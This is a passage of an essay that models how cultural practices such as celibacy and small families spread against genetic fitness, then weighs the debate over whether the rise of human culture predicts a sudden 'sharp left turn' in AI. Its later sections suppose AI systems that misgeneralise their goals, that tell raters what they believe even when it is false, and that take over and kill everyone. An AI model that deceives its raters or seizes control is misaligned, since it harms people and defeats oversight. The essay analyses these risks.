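Suppose a practice cuts its followers' number of surviving children by a share *c*, and that all their children grow up following it. Each young person then meets one other at random, and a non-follower who meets a follower takes up the practice with probability *h*. While the practice is rare, having fewer children multiplies its share of the population by 1 − *c*. The meetings then multiply it by 1 + *h*, because nearly everyone a follower meets is a non-follower. The practice spreads if

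(1 − *c*)(1 + *h*) > 1, or *h* > *c*/(1 − *c*)

With *c* = 0.3, the practice spreads only if *h* exceeds 0.43. If *h* is 0.5, a follower has 30% fewer children than a non-follower but a cultural fitness of 1.05. The practice grows from 1% of the population to half in about 70 generations, and eventually reaches everyone. If non-followers had just enough children to replace themselves, the population then shrinks by 30% each generation.

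A practice that lowers its followers' genetic fitness too much to spread from a few people may still take over if enough people already follow it. With *h* = 0.4, it dies out when it is rare, but once more than 22% of people follow it, it spreads to everyone because non-followers meet followers more often. If a king imposed it on a quarter of his subjects, it would spread to the rest without further enforcement.

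The number of meetings matters even more. If each person meets twelve others in turn, *h* only needs to exceed 0.03. With *h* = 0.1, the practice goes from 1% to 99% in about eleven generations.

Marriott and Chebib simulated a similar conflict without fixing *c* and *h* in advance. Their agents travelled between food sites, following daily routines that set how long they spent foraging, breeding and swapping routines with other agents. An agent's genes supplied its first routines, and it could learn others. Each day it used the routine expected to yield the most food for the least energy. Breeding used energy and brought in no food, so routines without it came to dominate. Swapping also used energy, but routines that left no time for it could not spread, so the common routines usually included at least one stop for it.

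Meanwhile, the agents' genes continued to evolve towards more breeding. About 54% of agents that could not learn from others had children, compared with 36% of those that could. This second group bred mostly when young, before learning more efficient routines. In 21 of 100 runs, the population died out. Marriott and Chebib (2016), in *Modeling the Evolution of Gene-Culture Divergence*, describe such a population as having a "culture of celibacy".

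The simulation shows that the conflict can be fatal, but it leaves out the most obvious genetic response because all agents chose routines by the same fixed rule. If the rule had been heritable, agents that preferred routines involving some breeding would have left more offspring, and the preference might have spread soon enough to prevent a collapse.

### Celibacy

For lifelong celibacy, *c* is 1, so no value of *h* is high enough. Like the priests in Dawkins's example, celibates must recruit other people's children. If a priest influences 500 boys during his career and one in 400 becomes a priest, his cultural fitness is 1.25 and the priesthood grows, as long as other families keep having boys. The Shakers, a Christian sect, asked all their members to be celibate and depended on converts and adopted orphans. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century, but only a handful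 remain.

Celibacy may also harm genetic success less than it seems. Inclusive genetic fitness counts a person's effect on relatives who share their genes, as well as their own children. In 2022 Alberto Micheletti, Ruth Mace and colleagues reported on Tibetan villages in Gansu, China, where families often sent a younger son to a monastery. Men with a monk for a brother had more children than men whose brothers were not monks, probably because they had fewer rivals for the family's land and yaks. Grandparents with a monk among their sons also had more grandchildren.

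Brothers share half their genes on average, so a monk who gives up three children breaks even genetically only if his siblings have six more as a result. His parents are equally related to all their grandchildren, so for them three more are enough. A son's celibacy can therefore benefit his parents genetically even when it doesn't benefit him. Families who could spare a son may also have been better off to begin with, which would make the benefit look larger than it was. But the study makes celibate monks a poor example of a cultural practice spreading at the expense of genetic fitness, at least where parents decide who becomes a monk. The Shakers are a better example, though their decline shows how hard it is for a group to last on recruits alone.

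### Falling birth rates

Small families are a more important case because they have become common almost everywhere. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world average at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population usually needs about 2.1 to replace itself. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026) reports newer estimates that put 136 countries and territories below that level, compared with four in 1950, and South Korea at 0.76 births per woman.

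Global fertility may now be below replacement too. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who estimate that women have at most 2.19 children on average. They put the global replacement level at about 2.20, partly because more children die young in poor countries. They accept that this difference is smaller than the likely error.

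Parents with fewer children might have more descendants eventually if those children did better in life. Anna Goodman and colleagues tested this in 2012 with records of 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and all their descendants. Children from small families did better at school and earned more. But people who had fewer children also had fewer grandchildren and great-grandchildren, so having a small family reduced their genetic fitness.

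Boyd and Richerson suggested that small families spread because people copy those with prestige. Teachers and managers often postpone having children while they study, and then influence many more people than the average parent does. In the model above, a fall from five children to two means *c* = 0.6. For small families to spread with one meeting, *h* would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible, but with twenty meetings it only has to exceed 0.047.

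Brazilian television provides good evidence that copying affects fertility. The Globo network's soap operas, in which most of the leading women had one child or none, reached different areas in different years. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found in 2012 that women became about 5% less likely to give birth in a given year once their area could receive the network. This effect is much too small to explain Brazil's fall from about six children per woman to about two in forty years.

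Economists usually explain the decline in fertility by the cost of children, which includes lost earnings and long schooling. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered housing costs, economic uncertainty, government policy, social norms and smartphones, and concluded that none could explain the whole decline. They speculate that modern societies have made large families more expensive and childlessness easier. Low fertility does not seem to require wealth, since Colombia's rate has fallen to 1.01 births per woman and Thailand's to 0.87. South Korea spent about $270 billion over sixteen years on encouraging births and its rate kept falling, but this is weak evidence against the economic explanation, because the spending came to roughly $40,000 per birth, much less than it costs to raise a child.

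Another explanation is that our environment has changed faster than our desires. Before contraception, people who wanted sex and cared for the resulting babies would have large families whether or not they wanted many children. Natural selection for a strong desire for many children was therefore weak, and contraception now lets people satisfy the older desires without having large families. This can't be the whole explanation either, because birth rates in France began to fall in the eighteenth century, long before modern contraceptives.

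These explanations can all be partly true. A couple who stop at one child because rent is high are responding to their circumstances, a change that belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. If their friends then come to see one child as normal, selection among practices has begun as well. Falling birth rates are therefore strong evidence that people do not act to maximise their genetic fitness, but much weaker evidence that cultural selection is the reason.

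### How long is the leash?

In 1981 Charles Lumsden and E. O. Wilson argued that natural selection keeps culture "on a leash". Genes build the brains that learn traditions, so if a tradition greatly reduces how many children its followers have, selection will favour people whose brains resist it. El Mouden and colleagues similarly expect genes and culture to evolve against each other whenever cultural and genetic fitness are not perfectly aligned.

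But genetic evolution may take a long time to counter a practice that lowers fitness. Suppose everyone follows a practice that reduces the number of children by 30%, and a genetic variant makes its carriers 10 percentage points less likely to adopt it. The carriers' average fitness is 0.73 instead of 0.70, an advantage of 4.3%. The variant would take about 220 generations, or 5,500 years, to go from 1% to 99%, but a population of a billion that shrank by 30% a generation would be down to one person after 58 generations. *Signatures of selection with cultural interference* (Fogarty and Otto, 2024) also shows that cultural traits can change how efficiently selection acts on genes, so the real response could be even slower.

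Some of the best evidence that genes constrain culture comes from Taiwan, where poor families used to adopt a baby girl and raise her with the son she would later marry. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and divorced more often than couples who met as adults. People who grow up together seem to find each other unattractive, probably because selection has favoured avoiding incest. This aversion made the marriages less successful, but the custom was still common for generations.

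In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Waring and Wood (2021) think the best evidence that genes once limited culture comes from early stone tools, which stayed much the same for nearly two million years, perhaps because the toolmakers' brains could not support anything more complex. But small populations could also have slowed improvement, as in Henrich's model of Tasmania. Waring and Wood also suggest that early humans could not easily pronounce "f" and "v" because genes gave them a different bite. Damián Blasi and colleagues, who proposed the link between bite and speech in 2019, attribute the change in bite mainly to softer food, which wears down teeth less during a person's life. If they are right, culture changed people's bodies in this case without changing their genes.

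Boyd and Richerson accept that genes affect what people learn, but their models do not include a fixed limit on how far culture can go. In their view, traditions create conditions that select for different genes, and those genes make further traditions possible. Dairying and lactase persistence are good evidence that traditions can affect which genes are selected. The growth of the human brain might support the whole claim, if larger brains spread because they could store more useful traditions, but other causes are hard to rule out. This claim does not imply that the traditions people adopt will increase their genetic fitness.

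### Competition between groups

If genes respond too slowly to a harmful tradition, competition between groups may eliminate it first. In cultural group selection, a custom spreads because groups that have it grow faster, conquer their neighbours, or attract migrants and imitators. This process can favour customs that harm the individual, such as risking one's life in war, if they help the group enough.

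Let *F* be the share of the variation in a trait that lies between groups rather than within them. According to the Price equation, the custom spreads if the benefit to a group from having more followers is greater than (1 − *F*)/*F* times the disadvantage to a follower compared with others in the same group. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries and estimated that *F* is about 0.08 for cultural values and 0.005 for genes. The benefit must therefore be more than about 12 times the disadvantage for culture and 200 times for genes. Group selection is much more plausible for customs than for genes, although a ratio of 12 to 1 is still hard to meet.

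Direct evidence suggests cultural group selection is slow. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson collected reports of warfare in New Guinea and found that between about 2% and 31% of groups broke up or died out each generation. They calculated that at such rates a beneficial custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to replace its rivals. That is fast enough to have shaped farming societies, but too slow to explain most changes in the last few centuries.

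Steven Pinker objected to group selection in a 2012 essay, *The False Allure of Group Selection*. He pointed out that successful groups do not usually produce many daughter groups that resemble them. They get larger, richer or more powerful, and their leaders often adopt new customs on purpose. He argued that calling this selection adds little to ordinary history. He also thought that reputation, reciprocity and coercion explain most of the sacrifices people make for their groups. A state can force conscripts to fight, for example, so their service is not evidence that people evolved to fight for their group.

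The first objection is weaker than it looks, because the Price equation requires only that groups with some customs influence later groups more than groups with other customs do, not that groups reproduce like organisms. The second is stronger, because a custom that benefits its followers through their reputation can spread without competition between groups.

Micheletti (2020) identifies another problem in *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness*: the theory does not separate selection on biological fitness from selection on cultural fitness. The difference matters for birth rates. A group with small families loses if groups compete on population size, but a rich country with small families may win if they compete for imitators, in which case its neighbours will have fewer children too.

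The economist Robin Hanson argues that competition between groups used to keep culture adaptive and no longer does. He calls the result cultural drift, meaning uncorrected harmful changes rather than random drift. In his account, the world once had thousands of peasant cultures that often suffered war, famine and disease, so bad customs died out with the people who followed them. Today trade and media have merged most of these cultures, few societies collapse, and activists change customs faster than anyone can learn whether the changes work.

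Falling birth rates are his main evidence. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found a long-term decline in 219 of 236 countries and territories. But they also found that country-specific trends have recently contributed more than the shared worldwide one, which would be surprising if a single global culture were responsible. The New Guinea figures are another reason for doubt. If group selection took 500 years or more even where groups often died out, it may never have corrected harmful customs quickly.

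Hanson thinks that isolated groups with large families, such as the Amish, could eventually replace the main culture. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, and their number doubles roughly every twenty years. If this continued for two centuries, there would be about 400 million. In the earlier model, their separate schools and limited use of television keep *h* low. The forecast depends on the Amish staying separate as their number grows a thousandfold, and staying separate would be much harder at that size than it is now.

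### Is culture replacing genes?

Waring and Wood go further than Boyd and Richerson and argue that culture is gradually taking over from genes as the main way humans inherit adaptations. One reason they give is that traditions can change much faster than genes, so culture may solve a problem before genes have time to respond. They call this cultural pre-emption, and the Central Asian herders' practice of fermenting milk may be an example. Waring and Wood also expect groups to become more important than individuals, because hospitals, schools and armies need many people.

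In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, a preprint of the theory they published in 2025, Waring and Wood divide this process into three stages. Genes first evolve to make culture possible, then genes and culture adapt to each other, and finally culture pre-empts most genetic change. They think humans have recently entered the third stage but are far from completing it, and they accept that genes still have an overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits.

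Biologists had already doubted that humans could make such a transition. Stephen Stearns argued in 2007 that migration keeps human groups too genetically similar for selection among them to be strong, and Eörs Szathmáry wrote in 2015 that the groups are too short-lived. Waring and Wood reply that only cultural differences between groups matter, and that these can survive much migration. This answers Stearns's objection better than Szathmáry's. Unlike a cell in a body, a person can belong to a nation, a church and a company at once and leave any of them.

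Waring and Wood propose to measure the transition with two indices. One is the share of differences in fitness that lie between groups. The other compares how much of the variation in people's traits culture explains with how much genes explain:

*T* = culture's share/(culture's share + genes' share)

Suppose culture explains 20% of the differences in reading ability in a country and genes explain 30%, so *T* is 0.4. If the government then gives every child the same excellent schooling, culture's share might fall to 5%, and *T* would fall to 0.14. Judged by the index, culture would have become less important, even though everyone would now depend on it more. The same problem arises when Waring asks, in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, whether your genes or your country matters more for your life. The answer depends on whether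 you compare yourself with people in other countries or with your neighbours.

Their best examples are medical, such as Caesarean sections, which save mothers and babies who would once have died and so weaken selection against babies too large for the birth canal. In 2016 Philipp Mitteroecker and colleagues calculated that births with such babies should have risen from about 30 per thousand to between 33 and 36 since the middle of the twentieth century. This is a prediction from a model, not a measurement. Even if it is correct, it shows only that culture has weakened selection on one trait. The genes for that trait are still inherited and still changing.

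Selection still acts on the number of children people have, even when medicine keeps nearly every child alive. Most differences in fitness then come from family size, so any variant that affects it will change in frequency. A variant that raised the average from 1.5 children to 1.53 would have a 2% advantage, about twice the typical selection coefficient that Akbari and colleagues found in ancient genomes.

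## Does the rise of human culture predict a sudden jump in AI capabilities?

People who lived 100,000 years ago had brains much like ours, but humans have flown, split atoms and walked on the Moon only in recent centuries. Some AI researchers think that AI systems could also become far more capable in a short time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, calls this the "sharp left turn". He predicts that an AI's capabilities will suddenly generalise to many new fields, but that its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the goals its developers intended, will not. How fast human abilities grew is relevant to the claim about capabilities.

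Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects some team to build an AI that can master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats. He expects training to produce this general ability because the same methods of accurate thinking work in many different fields. He calls humans the one real example we have of intelligence developing, and they reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. Natural selection worked continuously, but records for airspeed, altitude and cargo rose sharply once humans built machines. Soares argues that AI systems need not redesign themselves for a similar jump to happen, because humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

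Culture explains Soares's examples better than brains do. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and the first aeroplane flew in 1903. The Wright brothers' brains were hardly different from their great-grandparents', so the sudden rise in airspeed came from what people had learned from one another. Soares mentions the objection that culture gave humans their advantage and that nothing within our existing culture could do the same again, but he chooses not to argue the point.

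### Pope's reply

Quintin Pope developed that objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which won a first prize in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He argues that in most species, what an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Human culture preserved some of what people learned, so each generation could start from what earlier ones had found out. Brains had been improving gradually, but the improvement mattered much more once discoveries could accumulate.

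Pope also estimates how much faster culture advances than genes. At two updates a second, a person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If one in 10,000 of those brain updates became a lasting part of culture, culture would gain about 120,000 updates per generation and advance some 100,000 times as fast as genes.

The multiplication is correct, but it counts updates instead of information, so it gives the relative speed only if one brain update is worth as much as one generation of selection. Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more, but he doesn't measure either. A generation of selection acts on many genes across a whole population. If we use the 600 bits per generation that Hledík and colleagues calculated for a population of 10,000, and count one bit per lasting brain update, culture is only about 200 times as fast.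 But Pope also counts only one brain. If 10,000 people each contributed different discoveries, that ratio would be 10,000 times higher. The true figure could be far above or below 100,000.

The share of learning that persists is also a guess. If it includes everything one generation passes to the next, chimpanzee culture should outpace chimpanzee genes too, since young chimpanzees spend years learning from their elders how to crack nuts. But their offspring learn the same technique, so nothing accumulates. The share should include only additions to what the species knows, and Pope has no measurement of how many an average person makes.

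Pope also argues that AI developers don't waste learning as evolution did. To do so, a company would have to run a learning process for about a billion steps, delete everything learned, adjust the initial design slightly and start again. He says the best way known to get ability from a given amount of computing power is to train one big model, not millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. Researchers have tried putting one learning process inside another, and Pope describes a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing power in the inner process as in the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation.

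Companies usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each one uses far more computing power than the last. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the newest. Even perfect reuse of that earlier training would not cause a jump in capabilities like the one humans made.

He concludes that the human jump had a cause specific to evolution and is not evidence that AI capabilities will jump. He also notes that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. This is good evidence that those aspects improve smoothly, but other abilities could still appear unexpectedly.

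### Was culture only a wider channel?

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, doubts Pope's account of evolution. According to *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, an essay that compares the main positions, Kulveit's central complaint is that nobody agrees on which innovation set humans apart. The candidates include symbolic language, accurate imitation and new social structures.

Kulveit argues that animals had many ways to pass on information besides genes, including imitation, hormones and changes to their surroundings. Passing on information this way is useful enough that it evolved repeatedly. If passing on more of what brains learn would have brought an enormous gain, it is surprising that other species did not evolve to do so. He also mentions mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. These cells show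 that a monkey's brain registers others' actions, but not that monkeys can learn complicated skills by copying them.

He suggests instead that culture began a new search for useful ideas, which ran in many brains at once and continued after they died. Our ancestors might then have lacked a particular innovation rather than a wider channel. An old telephone line can carry much more data than a voice call uses, and a modem at each end uses the spare capacity without changing the wire. If language did something similar for imitation, a small change could have had a sudden and very large effect, and a small change in AI might do the same.

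Pope answered that the animals' other channels were saturated. These channels gave each generation a fixed head start, whereas human culture could keep growing. Suppose, for example, that a group of chimpanzees invents two techniques per generation and forgets 10% of those it has. Its stock settles at 20 techniques. If better imitation halves the rate of forgetting, the stock rises to 40 and stops there.

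Suppose that people invent by combining techniques they already know, so the number of inventions grows with the stock of techniques. If they add 5% per generation and forget 6%, the stock shrinks, but if they forget only 4%, it grows by 1% per generation and doubles about every 70 generations. Pope is therefore right that a head start is different from continued growth. But a slight improvement in memory, language or invention can be enough to start that growth, which supports Kulveit's doubts about whether we know the cause.

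The animal experiments described earlier also count against saturation. Bumblebees and chimpanzees had not managed to invent certain techniques but learned them from trained demonstrators, so they could pass on more than they normally do. Pope later said that unused learning capacity was necessary for the human jump but may not have been sufficient. This claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open what else was needed and whether AI already has it.

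### How much evidence is one jump?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Pope's title claims too much. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he argues that if human civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, we would surely consider a sudden jump in AI less likely, so the jump in human history must be evidence for one in AI.

The size of this effect depends on how probable the human jump was without a general tendency for learning systems to jump. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that this tendency exists, and that it would have made the human jump certain. If the jump was 90% likely even without the tendency, seeing the jump raises the 50% to only 53%. If the jump was 50% likely without it, the figure rises to 67%. In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope puts the probability close to 100% either way, which would make the human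 case almost no evidence. Being that confident would require a good understanding of what started cumulative culture, and Kulveit says we lack one. The human jump is therefore some evidence for a general tendency, but probably not much.

Mowshowitz also objects to Pope's conditions for a repeat of the human jump. Pope says developers would have to create an inner learner deliberately, give it billions of times more optimisation power than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. Mowshowitz asks why the ratio must be in the billions, when an inner learner might only need to be better at the tasks that matter. Pope replies that he was describing a repeat of the human mechanism, not every way AI could suddenly improve. His conclusion therefore doesn't rule out a jump with a different cause.

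### Generation, selection and accumulation

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brains learn and what this implies for AI, thinks Pope describes only part of what culture needs. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) says progress has three requirements: people must generate and pass on ideas, select the better ones, and keep building on those without a fixed limit. Language models are clearly good at the first, but he argues that the models publicly available when he wrote could not do all three to any significant degree.

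His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new information. They can judge whether an idea makes sense, and they get better at this with practice. AlphaZero, an AI that learned chess by playing itself, could also keep improving without new data, but the rules of chess determined who had won each game. Few fields have such a reliable test of success. In war, for example, no program can determine in advance whether a strategy will work.

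Pope had made a similar point when he described how a model could train on its own answers. The model produces many answers, a checker scores them, and the model trains on the best. As with fishers choosing hooks, improvement depends on being able to tell better from worse. Suppose that 10% of the model's answers are correct. A perfect checker leaves only correct answers to train on. If the checker also accepts a tenth of the wrong answers, about 53% of the accepted ones are correct. If it accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the figure stays at 10%.

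Byrnes expects that future AI systems will have all three ingredients in every field. He thinks the change will probably take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. That would still be very fast compared with human history, but developers would have some time to notice it.

### What corresponds to culture in AI?

Much of the disagreement comes from how people match the parts of human evolution with the parts of AI development.

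| Comparison | Genome | Learning in one lifetime | Culture | The jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection as training | Trained parameters | What a model learns while in use | Knowledge that models build up after training | Still to come |
| Genome as computer code | Architecture and training program | Training | Training data | Has largely happened |
| Programmers as designers who leave | Learning method and built-in rewards | Training that continues during use | Discoveries that AI systems make without supervision | Depends on whether they can accumulate discoveries |

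Soares's argument relies on the first comparison. Its weakness is that a genome contains far too little information to hold what an adult knows, whereas a trained model's parameters hold a great deal of what it knows. The second comparison is close to Pope's view and fits current methods better, since a language model starts with random parameters and learns from text that people took thousands of years to produce. In this sense a model has the benefits of human culture from the start, so it cannot gain them later in a sudden jump.

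Byrnes accepts the second comparison but adds the third to allow for what AI systems might do later. He imagines a designer who creates humans, leaves them alone for 100,000 years and returns to find cities and aircraft. A model with access to human culture may not be able to extend it as people did, so the second comparison alone can't rule out another jump.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, compared culture with training long before this debate. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (Bengio, 2012) suggests that brains learn by small adjustments, much as networks do in gradient descent. A learner can therefore get stuck at a local minimum, where any small change increases its error, just as natural selection can stop at a local peak in fitness. Hints from other people may help the learner escape. A child who would never work out the idea of a prime number alone can learn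 it from a few well-chosen examples.

Bengio distinguishes four processes of adaptation, each faster than the one before: genetic evolution, culture, individual learning, and the moment-to-moment interpretation of what we perceive. Individual learning corresponds to gradient descent, and culture to a search by many learners who exchange partial solutions. Combining partial solutions can save a lot of work. A problem with 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million combinations to try, but if one person can solve the first ten choices and another the last ten, they need to try only 2,048 between them. He points out that real ideas rarely separate so neatly.

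His evidence comes from experiments he describes in which deep networks with different random starting points never reached the same solution. Networks first trained one layer at a time reached better solutions, which the others did not find by chance. But Bengio presents his account of human culture as hypotheses still to be tested. Engineers have since found ways to train much deeper networks from random starting points, so the difficulty he began from is less general than it seemed. If he is right, language models benefit from centuries of hints in their training data, as Pope's comparison implies, and a group of models that exchanged ideas might find solutions that no single model could.

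### What has changed since 2023

Pope's claim that AI training wastes little learning depended partly on the methods of the time. Reinforcement learning has since become much more important for models that reason at length. Such a model may write tens of thousands of words on a problem before receiving one score. Training keeps the effect of that score and discards most of what the model worked out. This is closer to the situation of the animals in Pope's argument, although the ratio is still far below a billion. Writing a word also does not change a model's parameters the way an experience changes a brain. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* calls the gap between learning and correction "slack" and suggests that researchers might measure it by counting the reasoning steps between rewards.

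Models also increasingly learn from text that other models wrote. Pope saw this beginning in 2023 and thought it resembled human culture more closely than AI research does. He also considered it riskier, because training on the outputs of earlier models could have unexpected long-term effects. But he expected limits to how much AI systems could improve their own data without new experiments, just as scientists can get only so far by theorising.

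Memory is a third difference. Kulveit complained in 2023 that GPT-4 lost whatever a user had explained to it when the user opened a new conversation. Some assistants can now save notes and read them later, so they retain more of what they learn. But saving notes usually doesn't change the model's parameters, and the notes can preserve mistakes as easily as discoveries. By Byrnes's standard, a model would also have to remove ideas that turn out to be wrong, as scientists do when they revise a textbook.

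### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Pope thought that AI could still advance very quickly in two ways. AI systems might gather new data, for instance by running biology experiments much faster than people can. They might also contribute to AI research, with "a sharp upwards kink" when their contributions overtook those of humans. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many thousands of times faster than the one before.

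Mowshowitz thinks these processes are so similar to culture that they undermine Pope's distinction. An AI that improves the training of other AIs is acting much like people who improve their children's education. If AI systems could match human researchers, companies could also run many copies at high speed. He sees no reason progress could not become orders of magnitude faster.

There is now some evidence on this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic says its AI, Claude, cannot yet design and develop its own successor without human help. The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress, since more code need not make a model better. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its target of an AI researcher by March 2028.

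METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If so, without AI's contribution the scores would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before.

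Doubling overall progress may require much more than doubling research speed. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance does not by itself supply more chips or data, and that ideas become harder to find. For example, if half of all progress came from research and half from growth in computing power, research would have to go three times as fast to double the total.

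The estimate is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered these informal answers very weak evidence.

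Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the removals, saying the details could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to say by how much.

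Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI makes the company's progress about twice as fast, and said in August 2026 that its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the evidence that Anthropic removed.

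Even if the pace of progress has really doubled, it might not keep doubling. Suppose two years' worth of progress at the old rate now takes one year, and each further block of the same size doubles the speed again. The next block takes six months and the one after that three months, so all the blocks after the first would together take one more year. Cotra similarly says that a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, within a year if acceleration compounds. But if each block helps less than the last, so that the speed rises by 50%, then 25%, then 12.5% and so on, it would level off at just under five times the old rate. Both patterns begin with the same doubling, so one year of data isn't enough to tell them apart. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence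 in this conclusion.

So far the acceleration fits Pope's expectations better than a jump on the human scale, since a factor of two is far smaller than the factor of 100,000 he estimated for culture. But the kink he described would come when AI contributes more than people do, and METR found that people still led the research and used AI mainly as an assistant. The figures are also not a direct test of Soares's claim, because steady help from AI could double the rate of progress without any model suddenly mastering many new fields. A model could also make that sudden leap even if AI had contributed nothing to its design.

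## Does human departure from genetic fitness predict misaligned AI?

The other half of Soares's prediction, that an AI's alignment will not generalise along with its capabilities, also rests on human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever raised our ancestors' inclusive genetic fitness. They evolved hunger, lust and other feelings that usually led to surviving children, but not a desire to pass on their genes, which they could not have known about. Modern humans can understand genes, yet, as Soares points out, they invented condoms and would resist anyone who told them to stop enjoying food and calculate what to eat for the sake of their genes. He expects something similar from AI training. An AI may do what its developers want in familiar situations without having the goal they intended, and the difference will matter once it is much more capable.

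Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of the book by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare the goals of future AI systems to the human taste for ice cream, which would have been hard to predict from natural selection. They conclude that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and that AI systems more powerful than us would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

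### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weak conclusion is that training a model on an objective does not necessarily give it that objective. Training responds only to what a model does, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose raters reward a chatbot for answers they believe, and their beliefs are right 98% of the time. A model that always told the truth would earn a reward for 98% of its answers, while one that told raters what they believed would earn a reward every time. If people later asked about subjects on which the raters were wrong half the time, the second model would give false answers to half the questions.

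Human evolution is a good example of the weak conclusion, and there are simpler ones. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the AI often ignored it and ran to the end.

The strong conclusion is that developers should expect such failures by default, and that the failures will be disastrous. One species is too little evidence for this, and humans are the only species that has ever been able to understand genetic fitness. Soares therefore adds a reason why goals should generalise worse than abilities. Many kinds of training push an AI towards accurate thinking, but nothing similar pushes its goals towards the ones its developers intended. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes attributes the difference to feedback, because experiments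 can show that an idea is false but not that a goal is bad.

Other researchers think goals will generalise more easily than abilities. Byrnes illustrates their view by noting that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is against making one. If a model learned human preferences this well, they could guide it in situations its training didn't cover. Byrnes doubts that those preferences would survive once a model could keep developing new ideas and options without supervision. The disagreement is about how firmly training fixes a preference, and evidence from human evolution can't settle it.

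### Have humans really abandoned fitness?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell denies that humans have departed from genetic fitness. There are about eight billion humans and at most 300,000 chimpanzees, so humans have over 25,000 times as many copies of their genes. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, left by clever dinosaurs or elephants that died out. But there is no sign that any earlier species became that clever, so the lack of ruins is little evidence of what happens to those that do.

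Critics replied that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, even if the population shrinks, as with the pushy aphids. Farming and medicine greatly increased the number of humans, but they could not increase every gene's share.

A species can't succeed or fail by this measure, because the shares always add up to 100%. The measure is more useful for individuals, who plainly don't do what would most increase their own share. Byrnes observes that if they did, men would offer their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. A man with two children who fathered twenty more by donation would have eleven times as many children for very little effort, yet most men never try.

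Cannell considers the choice of measure a minor detail. He says the AI failure that people fear is human extinction, and human genes have not come close to extinction. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks imperfect alignment must be fatal. But human genes are safe partly because billions of people want different things, and some of them want large families. A single AI that took control of the world would not have this variety of goals.

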